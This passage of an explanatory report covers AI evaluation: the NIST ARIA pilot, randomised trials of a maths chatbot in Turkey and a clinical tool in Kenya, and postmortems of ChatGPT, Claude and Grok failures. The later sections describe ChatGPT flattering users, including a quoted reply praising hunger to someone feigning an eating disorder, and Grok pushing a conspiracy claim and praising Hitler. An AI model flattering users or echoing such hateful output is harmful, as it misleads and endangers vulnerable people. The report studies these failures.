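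Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results. The field testers may have missed faults that annotators would notice, the application may handle isolated scripted questions badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. NIST's detailed scores are evidence against the first explanation. On basic functionality, annotators gave the scripted conversations a risk score of 9.00 and the field testers' conversations only 1.88, so annotators also saw far fewer problems in ordinary use. The script may be partly to blame. One of its prompts is a complaint that the ingredients include no cheese, which would make little sense if the application received it without the earlier exchange.

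The television guide, by contrast, may have withheld too much information. Its typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, which scored 0 for risk, but rated its helpfulness and completeness only at the midpoint of the scale. NIST's definition of a broken guardrail includes withholding permitted information as well as releasing prohibited information. Annotators also marked some of the guide's answers as out of date, so excessive caution was probably not the only fault.

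ARIA did not measure real-world outcomes. Field testers said in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but the published scores leave out their answers, and nobody checked whether they cooked it. Even judging the conversations was difficult. Before calibration, annotators could not decide in 111 of 741 judgements whether an application had broken a guardrail.

NIST published its report on the pilot in November 2025, more than a year after the tests began. NIST plans to measure uncertainty, weight some answers more than others, and decide before testing which questions will count towards a score. In June 2026 its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page still described only material from the pilot, which suggests that no results from a second round had been published by then. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under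 wraps* describes a related two-day event in October 2024 at which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST never released the findings, reportedly for political reasons.

### How the divisions compare

*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a simpler division between evaluations of a model's outputs and "contextual" evaluations of human behaviour and wider effects. The table compares all of these schemes with the four levels.

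| Division | What it separates | What it omits or merges |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Capability, human interaction, systemic impact | Merges use of the product with changes in the user |
| CSET | Outputs, context | Merges use, behaviour and outcomes |
| ARIA | Scripted tests, hostile use, ordinary use | Omits long-term use and real-world outcomes |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Risks by stage, scope, source and time scale | Sorts risks, so has no sequence from outputs to outcomes |
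| The four levels | Outputs, use, effects on users, outcomes | No separate place for hostile use or effects on society |

The four levels are the most useful scheme for the late arrivals in the hypothetical pregnancy case, because the charity needs to distinguish a woman who stopped reading from one who read the warning and stayed at home. They are less useful for phishing, because the fraudster is a satisfied user and the person harmed may never have used the product.

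### Whether the levels can be separated

All these schemes face the objection that the levels are not independent. Users supply the chatbot's inputs, so their habits affect its outputs, and the outputs in turn change their habits. For example, a woman who has had to answer six questions about a mild symptom may describe her next symptom in only three words. The chatbot then has less information and gives a worse answer, even though its software is the same.

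Weidinger and colleagues accept much of this. They say the boundaries between their layers are gradual and that the opinions of people who label training data can feed back into a system's capabilities. Red teaming also crosses the boundary, since it shows both what a system will produce and how much effort a person needs to get that output.

This feedback matters because it can offset part of a safety improvement. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous and half the people who receive one act on it, so 5% of answers lead to a dangerous action. Engineers then halve the share of dangerous answers to 5%. If users behaved as before, 2.5% of answers would lead to a dangerous action. But if users come to trust the improved chatbot more and 80% of them act on a dangerous answer, the figure is 4%. Evaluators who looked only at outputs would think the danger had halved, although dangerous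 actions had fallen by only a fifth.

This makes it unwise to blame a fixed share of a failure on each level. It is also a reason to measure at more than one level, since the charity could detect the change in trust only by studying its users. Engineers can still hold the users' messages constant for a while by replaying stored ones through the old and new versions of a chatbot. But once the versions give different answers, the user's next stored message is a reply to something the new version never said, so a fair comparison from then on needs live users. The levels are best treated as places to take measurements, and a cause can act at several of them.

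### Assessing the whole deployment

By 2026 many assistants could search private files, send messages and change records, so the same output could have very different consequences in two products. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can alter a database. They trace risk to interactions among data, prompts, outputs, tools, memory and the user's authority, and they count human operators as part of the system. On this view, evaluators should assess a particular combination of model, context, data, tools, authority and human oversight.

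Suppose the charity lets its chatbot book ambulances. A false alarm used to cause a worried phone call, but now it could take the district's only ambulance away from somebody else. The model and its error rate are the same, but the chatbot has a new tool and the authority to use it. Requiring a nurse to approve each booking changes the risk again, along with the delay for a woman who needs the ambulance. Privacy also depends on the chatbot's tools. Training a model not to repeat personal details from its training data does not help if its search tool can open another patient's file.

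Natanzi and Tang survey security research and do not test whether assessing whole combinations catches more failures than testing the parts separately. Testing every combination would also be impractical, because three options for each of the six elements already make 729 combinations. A team can instead assess the combination it intends to release, then repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes one of the elements. The charity would therefore have to test its chatbot again before allowing it to book ambulances, even if the supplier had not changed the model.

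## 2024 to 2026: trials that compared good outputs with what people achieved

Dividing evaluation into layers did not show how often good outputs fail to help anyone. To measure that, researchers had to follow the same people from the AI system's answer to the eventual result, and preferably assign the product at random. Researchers did both in trials in a Turkish school and in Kenyan clinics. They also recorded what happened in between, so they could look for the step at which the benefit disappeared.

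### A maths chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in a trial of two maths chatbots. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that both raised practice scores, but students who had used the plain one later scored 17% lower than the control group on an unaided exam.

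*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial in about 50 classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In every session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

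Only the practice period differed between groups. Classes in the control group used their textbooks and notes. Others got a laptop with GPT Base, a plain chat interface much like ChatGPT. The rest got GPT Tutor, which had the same interface and model, GPT-4, but much longer instructions that teachers had helped to write. The scores below, out of 100, add each chatbot's estimated effect to the control group's average.

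| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Given the reported margin of error, the 17% loss could be anywhere from about 3% to about 30%. For GPT Tutor, the range is from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so the trial does not show that it improved learning.

A school that looked only at practice scores would have preferred GPT Base to textbooks, and asking the students would not have corrected the mistake. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

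### Evidence that students copied the answers

GPT Base might have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods through its mistakes, or by doing the work for them so that they learned little from the practice. To measure the mistakes, Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8%.

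Students' scores fell sharply on practice problems where GPT Base used wrong methods, but the researchers found no clear extra loss on the exam problems that matched those practice problems. This suggests that students copied its answers rather than learned its methods. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. This also suggests copying, because the students knew arithmetic well and should have caught more of the arithmetic errors if they had followed the working.

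The conversation records fit that explanation. Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer or repeated the question. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the chatbot. Over the four sessions, they increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for help.

Copying is probably the main cause of the exam loss, but GPT Base's wrong answers may also have contributed. The error analysis implies a loss of about 5.5 points at GPT Base's average error rates and 3.5 points on problems it always solved correctly, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss.

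The prompts help explain why copying was so easy. GPT Base had instructions to help the student through the process of solving the problem, but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully". A student who asked for the solution usually got it. GPT Tutor had instructions not to give full solutions, and to ask what the student had tried before giving as small a hint as possible.

Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student said the slope was 2, the model was to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope, which is 2/3. The model could therefore respond to that mistake without having to solve the problem.

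These instructions largely removed the exam loss, which makes them a good example of a Level 1 control for a Level 3 failure. But they both told the model to withhold answers and supplied it with correct ones, so the trial cannot show whether either change would have been enough alone. This matters because a ban on full solutions takes one sentence and can cover every problem, while teachers have to write new notes for each one.

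The exam came straight after practice, so the trial did not measure what students remembered months later. The control group had no laptops, so distraction by the device could explain part of the gap between GPT Base and textbooks, but not the gap between the two chatbots. Five class sessions did not use the version assigned to them, for instance because laptops arrived late, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

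A tool can also affect students who never use it. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave teachers a generative AI tool in another randomised trial in Turkish schools (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). Most of the teachers used it to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. The students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and they rated the courses as less enjoyable and less interesting. Tracing that failure would require comparing the lessons, because the students had no conversations with the tool.

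### Medical advice and the limits of simulated users

Unlike the Turkish students, who could copy a complete question from the page, someone asking about an illness has to decide which symptoms to mention and may leave out the one that matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is a randomised trial of this kind of use, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Sumant Ranji, who directs the CODEX centre at the University of California, San Francisco, considered the trial and other research on triage in the centre's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, and concluded that patients should not currently use publicly available language models for diagnosis or triage. He thinks clinicians, who learn to diagnose from incomplete and disorganised information, still have the advantage in real triage.

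In the invented pregnancy case, the charity could find where such a failure occurs by testing the same 100 emergencies twice and then checking what the women did. Suppose the chatbot sends a warning in 90 cases when given the full medical notes, but in only 65 when given what the women typed. Of those 65 women, 40 go to hospital promptly. The fall from 90 to 65 suggests that women are leaving out symptoms, so the chatbot should perhaps ask about vision whenever somebody mentions a headache. The fall from 65 to 40 happens after the warning, so better questions would not fix it.

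Recruiting 100 women is slow, so the charity might use simulated users, which are language models told to play the patient. They can hold thousands of conversations overnight. But a simulated patient that works from full notes may report the headache and the blurred vision in its first message, whereas a real woman would write "a bit of a headache". The charity would then get a result near 90 instead of the 65 it would get with real women.

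Artificial conversations can also make a product look worse than it is, as the meal planner's script may have done in NIST's ARIA pilot. Bastani and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their test message from the students' own records.

The charity could do something similar by running simulated patients on cases for which it already has real conversations, then checking whether they omit the same facts and give up at the same points as the real patients did. If they do, the charity can use them to compare new versions of the chatbot's questions. Simulated patients still can't show whether a woman will act on a warning, because they don't face practical obstacles such as getting to the hospital.

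### Warnings that clinicians left in place

A failure after a correct warning also occurred among trained staff in Kenya. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that commented on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button.

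Penda's quality team reviewed the tool's responses in 100 randomly chosen cases, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda responded by changing how advice reached clinicians.

In the new version, GPT-4o checked the notes automatically whenever a clinician finished an important section. A green tick meant no concern. A yellow bell meant there was advice the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up meant there was a serious concern that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician could still leave the decision unchanged.

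From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians with the tool to 49 without it. GPT-4o checked both groups' notes, so the researchers knew which warnings the second group would have received, but the software hid the results from those clinicians. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

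Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one final check was still red. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved few more problems than those who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. Clinicians could still have missed the alerts, not read them or chosen not to follow them.

Staff then watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the software was sending so many requests at once that it had become slow, and its advice sometimes came too late to be useful. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and coaches taught clinicians to write notes before taking the next step.

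In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also showed clinicians how their own left-in-red rates compared with their peers' rates. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

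One death early in the study shows why a separate record of what clinicians were shown was needed. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that time the software did not reliably show red alerts or record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so investigators could tell what the model had produced but not whether the clinician had seen it.

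### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure quality of care, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the relative reduction in errors, first for the month before active deployment and then for the seven weeks during it.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during active deployment | 95% range during active deployment |
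|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

During active deployment, the tool prevented about one treatment error every 14 visits. The same figures imply that physicians still found treatment errors in roughly 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

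Penda assigned the tool at random, but gave the extra support to everyone who had it. The later improvement could therefore also reflect faster software, better instructions or a month's experience. The support probably helped, since the left-in-red rate fell only in the group that received it, but Korom and colleagues cannot say how much. The reduction in testing errors was no larger with the support than before it.

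The physicians rated visits from the written notes alone. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may have been better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did the rating, compared with 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that a model may favour notes that clinicians wrote with another model checking them. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

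Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Patients' later behaviour was an even less reliable guide to quality. Only 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps the first group got the medicines they wanted. A clinic that treated a low rate of outside care as a sign of good care might therefore prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics.

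### The later trial of patients' health

A second trial at Penda, which began four days after the first study ended, tested whether better decisions led to better health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. The doctors who judged these cases did not know which group each patient was in.

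Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither comparison shows a clear effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because patients were spread unevenly between the groups. One clinic, Kawangware, contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and only 24 to the group without it.

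The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

The records suggest that some of the benefit may have been lost when clinicians didn't fully follow the tool's advice. Expert reviewers rated 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool produced better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. In 716 cases, the reviewers thought the clinician's decision about the advice was not justified.

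Nobody offered clinicians additional incentives to use the tool in this trial. The trial did not test whether the active support of March 2025 would have improved patients' health. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool, which left little room for improvement. Penda had only a little over 100 clinical officers, so many in the new control group had probably used AI Consult in the first study. If they had learned anything lasting from it, the two groups would have been more alike.

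Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart murmur, "something I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. A few such cases could matter greatly to the children while barely changing the failure rate. However, one clinician's recollection is not enough to establish what would have happened without the tool.

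### Which steps were randomised

The school and clinic trials used much the same method. The researchers kept the model fixed and changed either its instructions or whether people saw its advice, so the differences between those versions could not come from a better model. They then read the students' messages or the clinicians' responses to alerts to find out why the results differed. Random assignment supports the overall comparison, but much of the explanation for the differences rests on weaker evidence.

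| Causal claim | Evidence | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base lowered exam scores | Random assignment of classes | Repeat it in other schools with a later exam |
| Copying caused the loss | Messages and error rates | Ban full solutions for some classes without giving the model the answers |
| Seeing alerts reduced errors | Random assignment of clinicians | Have observers assess the visit as well as the notes |
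| Active support made clinicians heed alerts | Comparison before and after | Start the support in randomly chosen clinics |
| Better decisions improved patients' health | No clear effect of the tool in a randomised trial | Run a much larger or longer trial |

That heeding an alert prevents errors is also an inference. In Penda's first study, physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment alert was red and 33.6% of those where it was green. Resolving a red alert would not necessarily halve the risk, because the visits that stayed red may have involved harder cases.

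The tests in the table also differ greatly in the resources they need. A school could try different instructions within a term. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as hospital admission and death, would take more than 100,000 patients. A surrogate index, which combines several early measures to predict a later outcome, might reduce the resources needed to study such questions.

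### Whether newer models have narrowed the gaps

OpenAI has since improved on the models used in both the school's chatbots and Penda's tool. Scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3, according to OpenAI, while the use of such models in real care grew slowly. A new trial would be needed to show whether patients or students benefit from the newer models.

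In tutoring, a more accurate chatbot would give students better answers to copy. Their practice scores would rise, but the Turkish data are too imprecise to predict what would happen to the drop in their exam scores. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, although ChatGPT-4 reasons better. Its results concern universities, and both models are now old. Newer evidence that students use AI to avoid thinking includes the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

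At Penda, a better model could do worse if it were slower, because clinicians could not use advice that came too late. Penda therefore put speed ahead of the more careful answers of reasoning models. Improving the red alerts alone would also have limited value. In the second trial, reviewers had reservations about only 82 of the 1,000 alerts, but clinicians did not fully follow 805 of the 1,000.

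These figures leave out problems that the tool never flagged. In one case from the first study, a patient in early pregnancy received a medicine that was unsafe for her, and AI Consult did not suggest an alternative. A newer model might catch more such errors, and Penda could test this by running it on stored notes before showing its alerts to anyone.

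## 2025 to 2026: companies explain failures in their own chatbots

The researchers in Turkey and Kenya chose in advance what would differ between their groups, but a company that updates a chatbot for millions of people often changes several things at once and looks for the cause of a problem only after receiving complaints. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok) published postmortems of such problems. A postmortem describes a failure, its causes and what the company changed afterwards.

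### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained of excessive flattery. One person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

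OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers before any user sees them, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

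The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, all of which flattery can raise. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so it may have trained and tested the model with the same biased proxy.

OpenAI used the ratings in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score them 6 and 9. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 7.6 to 5.8, but if they have 60%, the flattering answer does, 7.4 to 6.8. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, but it said it believed that the update had weakened its main reward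 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt (its instructions), which was quick but left the retrained model in place. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

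OpenAI explained the failure after the rollback, and its explanation became less definite as it became more detailed. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". By 2 May it was listing several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI said only that they "may have played a part" in combination. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

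The rollback is good evidence that the fault lay in the update, but it cannot show which change mattered. OpenAI could find out by training versions of the model that each leave out one change and comparing their answers. It described no such experiment, so the thumbs-up reward remains a plausible contributing cause, and nobody outside the company knows how much it contributed.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because it gives testers like those in April a formal way to stop a release, though someone must still decide how much unease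 is enough to do so. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, had called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Neither post included measurements of how the flattery affected users, which later experiments studied.

### Three overlapping faults in the servers behind Claude

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. A few who wrote in English may have seen Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, while many others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three faults in the software that runs the models.

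| Fault | Began | Effect | Reach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Made very unlikely characters or words likely | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
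| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | Could drop the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The routing fault became much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

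That 30% is compatible with the much lower share of requests affected. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got none. An earlier notice from Anthropic, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, had mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That phrase described most of the month fairly but gave little idea of how bad the worst hours were or how many people had trouble.

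Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to a small group first. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach the right answer. The evaluations were also noisy. If 0.8% of requests fail completely, a benchmark score that is normally 90% falls by only about 0.7 points, which is easy to mistake for chance. An evaluation that ran only on correctly configured servers would show no fall.

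Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

The compiler fault was the hardest to find because an earlier workaround had hidden it. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, because different operations calculated the probabilities at different levels of precision and so ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they corrected the precision and thought they no longer needed it. This exposed a second fault, in a shortcut for finding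 the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes, and even turning on debugging tools could change its behavior.

Anthropic was more certain about some models than others. It confirmed the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 and sent the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the error. For Opus 3, it had user complaints consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back that model's software too, which was sensible because restoring the old code had little downside and did not require proof. Staff were still widening the diagnosis late in the investigation, adding Opus 3 to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that they had identified the root causes.

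Afterwards, Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its public systems. It promised tools to help engineers investigate user reports while protecting users' privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

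Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes to Claude Code and related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on.

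Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had shown slightly less intelligence and much less delay. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that people could raise it, but most stayed with the default, and the company restored high effort on 7 April. Anthropic had known about the loss from its tests but misjudged whether users would accept it.

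The second was a bug. On 26 March, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by deleting the model's old reasoning once, but the software deleted it on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the same bug made some users reach their usage limits sooner. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by employees. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

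The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

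These dates help explain why the causes were hard to find. Anthropic began investigating in early March, when two of the three causes did not yet exist. It had already reversed the first two changes by the time of Nolan's report, and it introduced the third change two days after the report. No single cause matched all the complaints, so anyone looking for one would have had to rule out each of the real causes.

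Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the fault was in the software around the models, but he relied on Anthropic's account, so this is not independent confirmation. The changes Anthropic promised in September 2025 concerned evaluations and debugging, but the new faults were in a different part of the AI system. This time, Anthropic said it would run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more employees use the exact version the public uses.

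Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the second fault. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than ordinary review because Anthropic already knew the code it chose was faulty.

### Grok's unauthorised instruction in May 2025

Grok replies publicly when people tag it in posts on X, so other users can see its failures. On 14 May 2025, it began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim. One user had only asked about a baseball pitcher's pay. The comments stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

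After more than a day of silence, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change bypassed an existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In the statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI claimed to have conducted a "thorough investigation" but did not describe it. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

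An inserted instruction is a convincing explanation for why Grok suddenly raised the same subject in conversations about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI did not say who inserted it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculated that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, might have been involved, but acknowledged having no proof. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also not clarified whether the same change caused a reply that questioned the Holocaust death toll.

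A similar case had occurred in February, when users who asked Grok for its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Two such changes in three months suggest that the weakness was in how xAI controlled access to the instructions, which an investigation would miss if it stopped at one person's misconduct.

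### Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025

The remedies announced in May did not prevent a worse failure on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments about people with Jewish surnames. That afternoon it stopped giving text replies. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the official Grok account said that staff were removing the posts and that xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it.

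xAI gave its explanation late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to surrounding code had brought back a set of old instructions. Engineers used ablation to identify the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. Under a hateful post, these lines could lead Grok to join in. Under a recipe they would do little harm, so a test without hostile posts could easily miss the problem. The statement describes no test before release and gives no results from the ablations.

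The Grok update was live for 16 hours, which means it ended at about 3 pm on 8 July. xAI said it had noticed bad responses that morning, so Grok apparently kept posting for hours while engineers investigated. They could have switched off its text replies before looking for the faulty lines.

Some of Grok's slanted replies came before the update of late 7 July that xAI blamed. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fast Company (2025) quotes a reply from that Saturday accusing Hollywood of "anti-white stereotypes". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on the morning of 8 July that users were linking Grok's rightward tilt to the new instructions. The later update may explain why Grok went on to praise Hitler, but it cannot have caused the Hollywood reply. xAI's explanation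 therefore covers the worst 16 hours but leaves out the company's earlier, deliberate change to the instructions.

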